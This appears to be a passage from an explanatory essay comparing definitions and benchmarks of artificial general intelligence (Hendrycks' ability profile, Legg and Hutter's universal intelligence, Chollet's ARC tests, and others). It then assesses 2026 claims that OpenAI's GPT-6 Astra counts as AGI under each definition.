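- attention
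- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and suppressing an impulse

The last two faculties on the list of ten, problem solving and social cognition, each require several of the basic faculties to work together. The list is a hypothesis, and a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten is expected to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

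The proposed test procedure has three stages. Evaluators give a system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to people, and then plot where the system falls in the range of human results. Evaluators should keep the test questions private and have an outside party check the tasks and results. They should also vary the format, because both people and models can do well or badly on a task for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

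Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. The people should have the same instructions and tools as the AI. For each faculty, the result is the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms, with an estimate of the uncertainty. There is no overall score, so evaluators don't have to choose between an arithmetic and a geometric mean across the ten faculties, but they still have to combine the task results within each one.

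This comparison with people supplies something Hendrycks and colleagues leave out. They define AGI by a well-educated adult but give no total score for any actual adult. Many would score well below 100, since full marks require competition-level geometry, multivariate calculus and a 90th-percentile result on Raven's matrices. They acknowledge that 100 describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which takes much more than a degree.

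Even the median is a demanding standard if a machine must reach it in every faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them (one half to the tenth power). People who do well in one faculty tend to do well in others, so the real proportion would be higher, but it can't be more than half.

Burnell and colleagues haven't reported results for any real system. Their three example profiles are hypothetical, and they say good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. So the framework is a plan for measuring progress, and the numbers people quote still come from the older scheme.

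### Whether human categories fit machines

CHC theory groups abilities by how people differ from one another. If people who do well on one memory test also do well on another, that is a good reason to group the two tests together. Machines need not show the same pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues cite evidence that many AI capabilities rise with the computing power used in training, but this doesn't show that the capabilities fall into the same ten groups.

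GPT-4's score for reading and writing illustrates the problem, because it got no marks for recognising and counting letters but full marks for writing. A person who can't count the r's in "raspberry" is unlikely to write a good essay, so a letter test is informative about a child's literacy. A language model receives text in chunks that often contain several letters, and it can fail the letter test for that reason alone. Image generation has the opposite problem, because an AI computes a picture directly, while a person has to imagine the scene and then draw it. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this difference but keep the task as a rough measure of imagination.

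Burnell and colleagues reduce the problem by judging only what a system can do, without assuming it works like a brain. For example, they don't divide memory into short-term and long-term mechanisms, because an AI may have neither. They leave speed off their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they still want evaluators to measure it. They also expect AI systems to have abilities with no human equivalent, such as perceiving through laser scanning.

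The human categories are still useful for finding gaps. If people can remember last week's instructions and a machine can't, the machine lacks something that people rely on, whatever the theory behind the test. A weak ability may not hold back the others, though Fourati assumes it will, based on research on people. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics with no long-term memory storage. But in some kinds of work, one weakness clearly does limit other abilities. Many of the failed projects in the Remote Labor Index came from systems that couldn't check their own designs by looking at them, and GPT-5 had scored zero for visual reasoning. Burnell and colleagues think that each faculty probably matters for some real tasks, but say that researchers still need to show which.

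### Whether equal weights make sense

In people, on-the-spot reasoning predicts performance on many other mental tests, which would be a reason to give it extra weight. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this relationship holds for AI. They weight all abilities equally to reflect uncertainty about which matter most, and say that other weights could be reasonable.

But the effect of equal weights depends on how the abilities are divided. The scheme gives three kinds of memory a total of 30 points and reasoning only ten. Merging memory storage and retrieval, then weighting the resulting nine abilities equally, would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 61. Leaving out speed instead would raise it to 60. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics together made up half the total, the score would be 68. Doubling the weight on memory storage and reducing the other weights to compensate would lower the score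 from 57 to 51. The points within each ability are also debatable. Speech recognition is worth four points and planning one, a ratio that would make little sense to someone choosing an assistant.

GPT-5 matches or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The evidence that GPT-5 is the more capable model is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is 57% of the way to AGI.

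### Whether a notebook counts as memory

The zero for memory storage depends on Hendrycks and colleagues' decision to turn off external tools for these tests. They describe document search and long context windows, which let a model consider more text at once, as "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. A programmer can paste an entire codebase into a model's context window, but this is expensive and doesn't work well for jobs that build on weeks of experience. A search tool can find a stored fact, but the system hasn't necessarily learned anything from it. Their example of real long-term memory is a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as the model gains experience.

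Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their products work inside, the parts may be hard to separate, and customers use the complete product. They admit that the same model would then seem more intelligent with better software around it, much as a person might with a calculator. They also accept that some tools defeat the purpose of a test. If a system can look up historical events online, a history quiz measures its ability to search. They would decide case by case which tools to allow, and give people in the comparison group the same ones.

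If GPT-5 got full marks for memory storage by using a built-in notebook, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 67 and its geometric mean from 0 to 61.

Burnell and colleagues have the better argument if the aim is to judge what a system can do. People rely on diaries and filing cabinets, and an employer wouldn't care whether an assistant remembered a client's preferences or had written them down. But looking up a phone number is an easy case. Hendrycks and colleagues also test whether a system can learn a multi-step procedure for cleaning data and apply it correctly to a new dataset a week later. A notebook would help only if the system had written down the right things, consulted them at the right time and could follow them in an unfamiliar case. Testing each system with and without its notebook would show how much its performance depended on stored notes, and harder versions of the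 procedure test would show whether it could apply those notes.

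## Definitions based on the ability to learn new tasks

A system gets only a small part of Hendrycks and colleagues' total score for learning a data-cleaning procedure and using it a week later. Other researchers put learning at the centre of their definitions. Chollet (2019) explains in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that this disagreement is old. In 1968 Marvin Minsky defined AI as making machines do things that would require intelligence in a person. John McCarthy wanted machines to do tasks they had never seen and that nobody had prepared them for. A chess program meets Minsky's definition but not McCarthy's, because it does only the task it was built for.

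McCarthy's idea is hard to turn into a test, because once someone writes down a list of tasks, a programmer can prepare a machine for them.

### A score across all possible environments

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter avoid this problem by putting every task a computer could pose on the list. They had collected about 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turned that phrase into a formula:

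$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- π is the agent, meaning anything that chooses its next action from what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
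- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- Υ is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum of its expected rewards after multiplying each by 2 to the power of −*K*.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent plays a game in which it guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Nobody tells the agent which game it is playing, so it can only do well across many environments by learning from what happens.

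The factor 2^(−*K*) halves an environment's weight with each extra bit of complexity. Some weighting is unavoidable because nobody can take an even average over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations. For example, most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

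Suppose only two environments existed. One is a game that rewards the agent for alternating between two buttons, and a 3-bit program describes it. The other is chess, which takes a 10-bit program to describe. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) A chess program plays perfect chess but never learns to alternate, while a simple learning program soon learns to alternate but plays terrible chess.

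| | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button game | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Universal intelligence | | 0.001 | 0.113 |

The simple learner scores more than 100 times as high. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program. They point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

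### Why nobody can calculate the score

Nobody can calculate *K* in general. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, a tester would have to check what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run for ever, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of randomness, which is useful even though no set of checks can prove that a sequence is random. A practical test might sample environments at random, or replace *K* with a measure that can be calculated. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests Levin's complexity, which counts a program's running time as well as its length.

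The dependence on a reference machine is a more serious problem. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so *K* depends on which universal computer runs the programs. On a machine that has chess as a built-in command, chess might take 2 bits and the button game 12. The chess program's score would then rise to 0.25 and the simple learner's would fall to 0.025, reversing their ranking although neither program has changed.

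Switching machines can add only a limited number of bits to any *K*, because a program of fixed length can translate one machine's programs for the other. A few extra bits hardly matter for a complicated object, but here ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by about 1,000, and the simplest environments have most of the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score comes almost entirely from those with 100 bits or fewer.

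Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of machine. They describe an environment in which one first action leads to maximum reward for ever and another leads to no reward for ever. If that environment has 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its arbitrary choice of first action. They prove that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some choice of machine gives a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Another choice puts AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises universal intelligence, close to the bottom.

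Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and they may be right. But there is still no agreed way to tell which machines are natural. Choosing a reference machine therefore has the same effect as weighting ten human abilities, but it is much harder to see what the choice favours.

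### Skill that a developer can buy

In a 2019 paper, François Chollet, then at Google, objects to measuring intelligence by skill alone, because a system's skill at a task also depends on what its designers built in and how much it has practised. He argues that with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, developers can make a system as skilled as they like. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks, given its prior knowledge and experience. A system gets more credit for tasks that differ more from what it has practised.

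Three programs might play a new card game equally well even though one learned it in 20 games, another learned it in 20 million, and the third uses a strategy its programmer wrote. A tournament wouldn't distinguish them, but Chollet would rank the 20-game learner highest, provided it didn't start out knowing more about card games than the others.

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that would also work on other tasks. We can't infer the same about a machine whose skill came from a programmer's knowledge or millions of practice games. After enough training, a test may contain hardly anything new to a system, which will then score well whether or not it can handle unfamiliar situations. A high score is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence. It is still good evidence of skill at the task, and Chollet agrees that skill is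 the right thing to measure when someone only wants the task done.

The definition is difficult to apply directly because nobody knows how to measure the prior knowledge of a model trained on much of the internet, or how much of that training counts as practice for a given task. To get around this, Chollet designed tasks that need very little knowledge and that nobody could have practised. They require only what developmental psychologists think people are born knowing, such as that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that small numbers can be added. The tasks use no words, arrows or cultural symbols.

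### Three versions of ARC

The result was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task has a few pairs of "before" and "after" coloured grids, each at most 30 cells by 30. The test-taker has to work out the rule, such as filling every enclosed area with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per task on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

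Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow at first. In 2020 the winner of the first competition solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best score in the 2024 competition was 53.5% according to the foundation, or 55.5% according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models then made rapid progress, and *PotARCin* (2026) describes the benchmark as nearly saturated.

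ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. The format is the same, but a task may require applying several rules in sequence or inferring what a symbol means. People need about 300 seconds per task. More than 400 untrained people helped calibrate the test. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% with a small model, while the grand prize required 85%. Competition entries run on limited computing resources, so their scores understate what the largest commercial models could do.

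The early history of ARC-AGI-1 gives some support to Chollet's theory. For years, training language models on more data improved their scores on most benchmarks but barely raised their scores on this one. ARC-AGI-1 scores rose when models began to reason at length before answering, as one would expect if the tasks required working out something new and not just recalling something learned.

But developers can use training data to raise a model's skill at ARC too. A company could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with both versions of ARC, whether by accident or on purpose. While checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it noticed that the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, which is ARC's own numbering, although the prompt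 mentioned neither the numbering nor ARC. This is good evidence that the training material included ARC data, but it doesn't show how much that data raised the model's score. A model may also produce the right grid without having learned a rule it could use elsewhere, so *PotARCin* tests whether models can reuse an inferred rule in closely related tasks.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, was the first major change of format since 2019, as the foundation noted in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Each task is now a small game on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. A player might discover that one key moves a block and that the level ends when the block reaches a certain spot. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

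Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means only that each game was solved by some of the people who tried it. A typical person might not be able to solve them all.

The foundation scores each level by dividing the number of actions a human takes by the number the AI takes, then squaring the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The human number is roughly the median among people who finished the level, so a system that scores 100% is about as efficient as a typical successful player. On many games it would do better than the typical player overall, who may not have finished.

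At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.4%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% and Grok 4.20 scored 0.1%.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with the one that preserved its reasoning state.

A reasoning model works through a problem privately before it replies. In the official setup that the foundation described at launch, only the reply carries over to the next turn, so the model loses any reasoning that it doesn't repeat there. This matters a lot in a game without instructions, where most of a player's knowledge consists of guesses about what each key does and what the goal might be. A model that loses those guesses has to reconstruct them from the record of play or use more actions to repeat its experiments.

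The scoring rule then magnifies the difference. If Astra had finished every level but used 26% more actions than the human baseline each time, it would have scored about 63%. Later levels count for more, so a system that matched people on the first four levels of every five-level game but never finished the fifth would score 67%. The gap between the two harnesses could therefore reflect a fairly small loss of efficiency or unfinished games, and the total score alone isn't enough to tell which.

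The 62.7% figure is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because the foundation designed its official setup to treat every model alike. The 99.9% figure is probably closer to what Astra can do when its software lets it keep track of its own thinking. Choosing between the two figures raises the dispute about notebooks and memory again.

The foundation has good reason to distrust harnesses. It hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on other games. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one, but on another game it scored 0% both ways. The researchers had supplied a strategy that suited only some games, so the higher score partly measured the researchers' intelligence. But preserving a model's reasoning gives it no strategy for any particular game, so the Opus result is a poor reason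 to dismiss Astra's 99.9%. The foundation expects the most general harness ideas to be built into commercial models, as step-by-step reasoning was.

Even a perfect score would not meet the foundation's definition of AGI, which requires a system to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games take people 20 minutes at most and are designed not to require language, acquired knowledge or quick reactions. Learning to be a nurse or a plumber takes years and requires all three. The private games differ from the 25 public ones, which makes them harder to train for, but a company could still invent games in the same format and train its system on them.

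The benchmark's history is another reason for caution. The foundation builds each version around tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI. A system that saturates one version has closed the gap the designers knew about, but others may remain. Models had nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1 before ARC-AGI-3 appeared, and the best of them then scored 0.5% on the new games. Still, Astra's rise is strong evidence against the view that the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 showed a lasting limit of current methods.

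### Already general, or never general

In their October 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the time already counted as AGI. The case for their view starts from how those models differed from Deep Blue, which was built to play chess. The same language model could translate a letter, summarise a contract or write a short program without being rebuilt. A user could even make up a rule, give two examples of it in the prompt, and often get a sensible third. These models were general if the word means "not built for one task".

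ARC-AGI-1 is the best evidence against Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. Language models that answer without extended reasoning did badly on its simple but unfamiliar puzzles, and the latest models of this kind still do, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. The models of 2023 would attempt almost anything, but they were poor at working out rules that their training hadn't covered. Someone who defines generality by the range of requests a system can handle can accept this and still agree with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, but Chollet can't, because he thinks a wide range of skills could just result from a wide range of training data.

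In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, reject the idea of human-like generality. They argue that people seem general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is the greatest chess player in history, yet a program running on an ordinary computer can easily beat him. In their view, he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. They argue that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, so a definition is wrong to treat those specialized abilities as general.

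They propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They don't expect one model to be best at everything, and think that different AIs should handle tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

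Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a human brain is general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true, but it is a stronger objection to Hassabis and Musk's claim about brains than to most definitions of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, require only the abilities of a well-educated adult, and a system can have or lack those abilities whether or not they are called "general".

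Goldfeder and colleagues' case against broader definitions relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, including countless ones with no pattern. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple patterns, so one agent can do much better than another across the whole range of problems. Goldfeder and colleagues also call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no system could be strong in every computable environment. That would be a good objection if the definition set a pass mark, but universal intelligence is a scale, and an agent can score higher or lower without reaching the top.

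The new proposal is also closer to AGI than its name suggests. It requires the ability to surpass humans at *any* human task, which is at least as broad as most definitions of AGI and sets a higher level of performance than many of them. Goldfeder and colleagues don't say what makes a task useful or which tasks a tester should use to measure the speed of learning. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that any claim of generality is undefined until someone settles such details, and this applies to "superhuman adaptable intelligence" too. The proposal's emphasis on specialisation is more useful as engineering advice, since a hospital that wants to predict protein shapes has no reason to pay for a model that can also do laundry.

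### What the learning costs

Joscha Bach objected that current systems need too much data and computing power. The objection about data follows from Chollet's definition. A person becomes fluent in a language after hearing a tiny fraction of the words that a language model trains on, and so learns more efficiently, even if the model ends up knowing more.

Chollet thinks evolution can't make up much of the difference in training between people and models, though a defender of the models could argue that a fair comparison should count it as part of people's training. He says evolution can pass on very little information, and only what stays useful over long periods, so he expects people to be born with little specifically human knowledge. On that account, a newborn starts with far less than a model that has finished its initial training.

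The objection is weaker when applied to a trained model learning a new task. If Astra can learn an unfamiliar game in about as many moves as a person, it learns that game efficiently, even if its original training was inefficient. That training should count against it only if it included something similar to the game, and outsiders can't easily check whether it did.

Legg and Hutter disagree with Bach and argue that the computing power a system needs is important but separate from its intelligence. A rat with human-level abilities, they say, would not count as more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. Bach's complaint would still matter a great deal to anyone forecasting the effects of AI, since a system that learns anything at enormous expense will replace few workers. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't settle this, because its score counts only moves in the game, and a model can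 do any amount of calculation between moves without losing a point. The foundation's leaderboard does, however, show what each run cost.

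## One system judged by several definitions: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. The same day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, posted that the model had saturated ARC-AGI-3, and he told reporters that people looking back in a few years might date the creation of AGI to "about this time". "I think it might be about this model," he added, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which ran the test, saw meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

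### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman's other remarks at the briefing were also ambiguous. He called it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* also quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He left users to decide whether Astra qualifies, then closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. Brockman seems to want room to say the era has begun without saying that any particular model is AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he guessed that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" would be Astra, its predecessor or its successor. OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch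 materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

Jensen Huang hedged less, writing on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived". Fortune (2026) reports that he credited Astra's training on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, after deleting an earlier post that gave the number as 300,000. He also promised 400,000 more chips. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026).

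This was Huang's second such declaration of the year, and TechSpot (2026) notes that he gave different grounds for the first. The first time, he did offer a modest definition. According to R&D World, an AI agent would meet it by creating an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

In September neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society observed, so anyone who wants to check the claim has to use a definition from elsewhere. Both men also have something to sell, though that doesn't make them wrong.

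Earlier in 2026, Brockman had come closer to stating a standard when he told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there". R&D World reported that he expected AGI to remain jagged, but with a floor high enough to do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. This is close to a minimum rule, under which a spectacular result in mathematics can't make up for failures at office work.

### Astra's uneven results

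OpenAI reported all the scores in this table itself.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Carry out technical work through typed commands | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Automate a workflow with many steps | 41.4% |

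The 56-point gap between the top and bottom rows depends on how hard each benchmark's tasks are, as well as on how good Astra is at mathematics and office work. Almost everyone would score close to zero on FrontierMath Tier 4. A good administrator might score 95% on AutomationBench, or 35%, and we would judge Astra very differently in each case. The published figures don't include human results, so we can't tell from them which it is.

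Astra often fails at the kind of work Brockman's floor describes. It fails more than a quarter of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0 and nearly six in ten on AutomationBench. It improved on OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, more in speed than in success rate. Sol scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 75 minutes per task, Business Standard reported, while Astra took about 40 minutes.

Within days of the claims by Brockman and Huang, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof still awaits independent scrutiny. The AGI Society concludes that Astra can't necessarily do alone what several systems can do together. The result may reveal a good deal about OpenAI's research, but it doesn't belong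 in Astra's profile because it isn't evidence that Astra can make such a discovery.

### Paid work

Under OpenAI's charter, Astra would count as AGI if it were highly autonomous and outperformed people at most work that has economic value. It is probably more autonomous than any earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI says that, given a goal, it can fill out forms, update records, build a website or troubleshoot software largely on its own. In one demonstration, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also looking for food and booking a tennis court.

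There is much less evidence for "outperform" and "most". A fair test would compare Astra's work with that of professionals in many occupations, as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index do, but the AGI Society and Business Standard cite results from neither benchmark. If the charter's definition is about what a system *could* do, it is therefore unknown whether Astra meets it. If the definition is about what machines are already doing across the economy, Astra does not meet it, because it had only just gone on sale.

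### Mental abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100 across their ten abilities, and no complete score for Astra seems to exist. Astra would presumably get full marks for mathematics, and its play on ARC-AGI-3 suggests it would do well on reasoning. Long-term memory storage is the likely obstacle. The consultancy Forrester notes in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that whatever Astra learns while playing "dies with the run".

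Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores memories in its weights or writes them on a scratchpad is a detail, and that scratchpads have worked far better than he would have expected. That is a reasonable view of what makes a product useful, but Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools for their memory tests, so a scratchpad can't earn those points. Under their rules Astra almost certainly fails, even if it gets full marks for everything else. Nobody will know whether it passes with a scratchpad until somebody runs the week-long tests.

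### Learning new tasks

The case that Astra is AGI is strongest under Chollet's definition, which concerns how efficiently a system learns. Astra scored high on ARC-AGI-3 and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Brockman also reports that OpenAI staff painstakingly wrote instructions over the year to show their models the right way to do various jobs, and that a number of these now make Astra's work worse because it finds better approaches by itself. Outsiders can't check this, but it is what one would expect from a model that depends less on its designers' knowledge.

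There is still no evidence about skills that take more than an afternoon to learn, so it is also unknown whether Astra meets this definition. But the best reason for saying no six months earlier no longer applies to Astra.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to a bet. On December 30, 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published ten tasks for AI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, sort them into three levels of difficulty:

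- Four are tasks one might expect of ordinary adults: follow the plot of an unseen film, answer searching questions about a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
- Two require an expert's ability: write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
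- Four are at the limit of human ability: write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, and translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that software can verify.

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel that both men accept will judge the result. Developers may adapt a system to a task, within a rough limit of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, but they can't enter ten completely separate systems. Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

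Public evidence about Astra bears on two of the tasks at most. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video-game task, although its grid puzzles are much simpler than most commercial games. Astra doesn't get credit for the Navier–Stokes proof, but it might for formalising it, which is close to the last task on the list. However, that is a single proof, and the proposed test requires success on all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Related skills don't establish success on the other eight tasks. The ability to format a contract, for example, doesn't show that a model can write a persuasive legal brief.

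The pass mark of eight is also strict, because three of the tasks call for work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. A system that did everything else would finish with seven, so it would need at least one achievement of that calibre to pass. Hardly any human could do this, which supports Forrester's complaint that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. But Marcus and Brundage only say that success would be strong evidence for generality. They don't say that a system with seven successes lacks it, so missing the mark is a poor argument that Astra isn't AGI.

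### Definitions that Astra passes

Forrester reaches the opposite conclusion from Marcus, using criteria it published in August 2025. It defines AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. Forrester thinks Astra meets the tools criterion because it wrote its own code libraries while playing unfamiliar ARC games. It also thinks Astra learns well enough within a single session, but considers it weakest on collaboration, which it calls "the thin leg".

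Forrester wrote its criteria down a year in advance, which was good practice and more than Huang did. But to reach the first of Forrester's four stages, a system only needs to act effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". That sounds a lot like narrow AI, and it is hard to reconcile with Forrester's own definition, which requires autonomy across domains.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity, because people can then ask it for an open-ended range of things. Astra easily passes this test, but its predecessors from several years ago did too, so passing it is no reason to date AGI's arrival to September 2026.

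| Definition | Best evidence for Astra | What is missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Operates ordinary software largely alone | Comparison with professionals across occupations | Unknown |
| Ten mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Mathematics and reasoning | A full score, and lasting memory without tools | Fail, almost certainly |
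| Efficient learning of any human skill (Chollet) | ARC-AGI-3 | Tests of skills that take longer to learn | Unknown |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | New games, one formalised proof | Trials of the other tasks, including prize-level work | Unknown, probably fail |
| Forrester's first stage | Builds tools, learns within a session | Reliable collaboration | Pass, on Forrester's own scoring |
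| Breadth of requests (Agüera y Arcas) | Accepts almost any request in words | Nothing | Pass |

The AGI Society's longer comparison starts with Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and also lists older proposals such as the coffee test and an "employment test". The society finds evidence on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but says that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on others. For the imitation game, it relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra can probably still do what its predecessors could, but the society itself warns against crediting Astra with what other systems have done.

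### Replies to the claim

Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the announcement an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Forrester replies that Marcus shifted the debate by switching from the definition he had helped Hendrycks and colleagues develop to the harder tasks in his bet. The switch makes little difference here, because there is no good evidence that Astra meets either standard.

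Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He said he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but such failures would only show that Astra isn't AGI if AGI requires a system to match people at everything. Brockman's standard from earlier in the year, a jagged AGI that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer, allows a few such failures, so he and Walsh may well agree about what Astra can do.

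Ben Goertzel says that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first is a weak objection, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would be AGI by most of the definitions in the table, even if it could do nothing more. His case therefore rests on the second, which is an impression from using the model. None of the benchmarks above was built to measure a creative spark.

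### Different verdicts from different families of definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tried to make this sort of comparison systematic in June, three months before Astra appeared. It groups definitions by what each counts as an achievement, then assesses the same claim under each group, that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

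GPT-6 Astra qualified as AGI only under definitions based on task performance. It did not qualify under those that place a system within a scheme of capabilities, use a profile of mental abilities, or are based on acquiring new skills. Economic definitions gave no answer, for lack of evidence that machines were replacing labour. Those who take a "deflationary" position refuse to answer yes or no. Aguilera Briones writes that three well-known definitions are three different quantities rather than three estimates of the same one.

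A second part of the method is to check who wrote the definition, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it and who may revise it. Huang's announcement would do badly on nearly all of these checks. Forrester's would also do badly, though less so, because the firm offers clients guidance sessions on what its verdict means for them.

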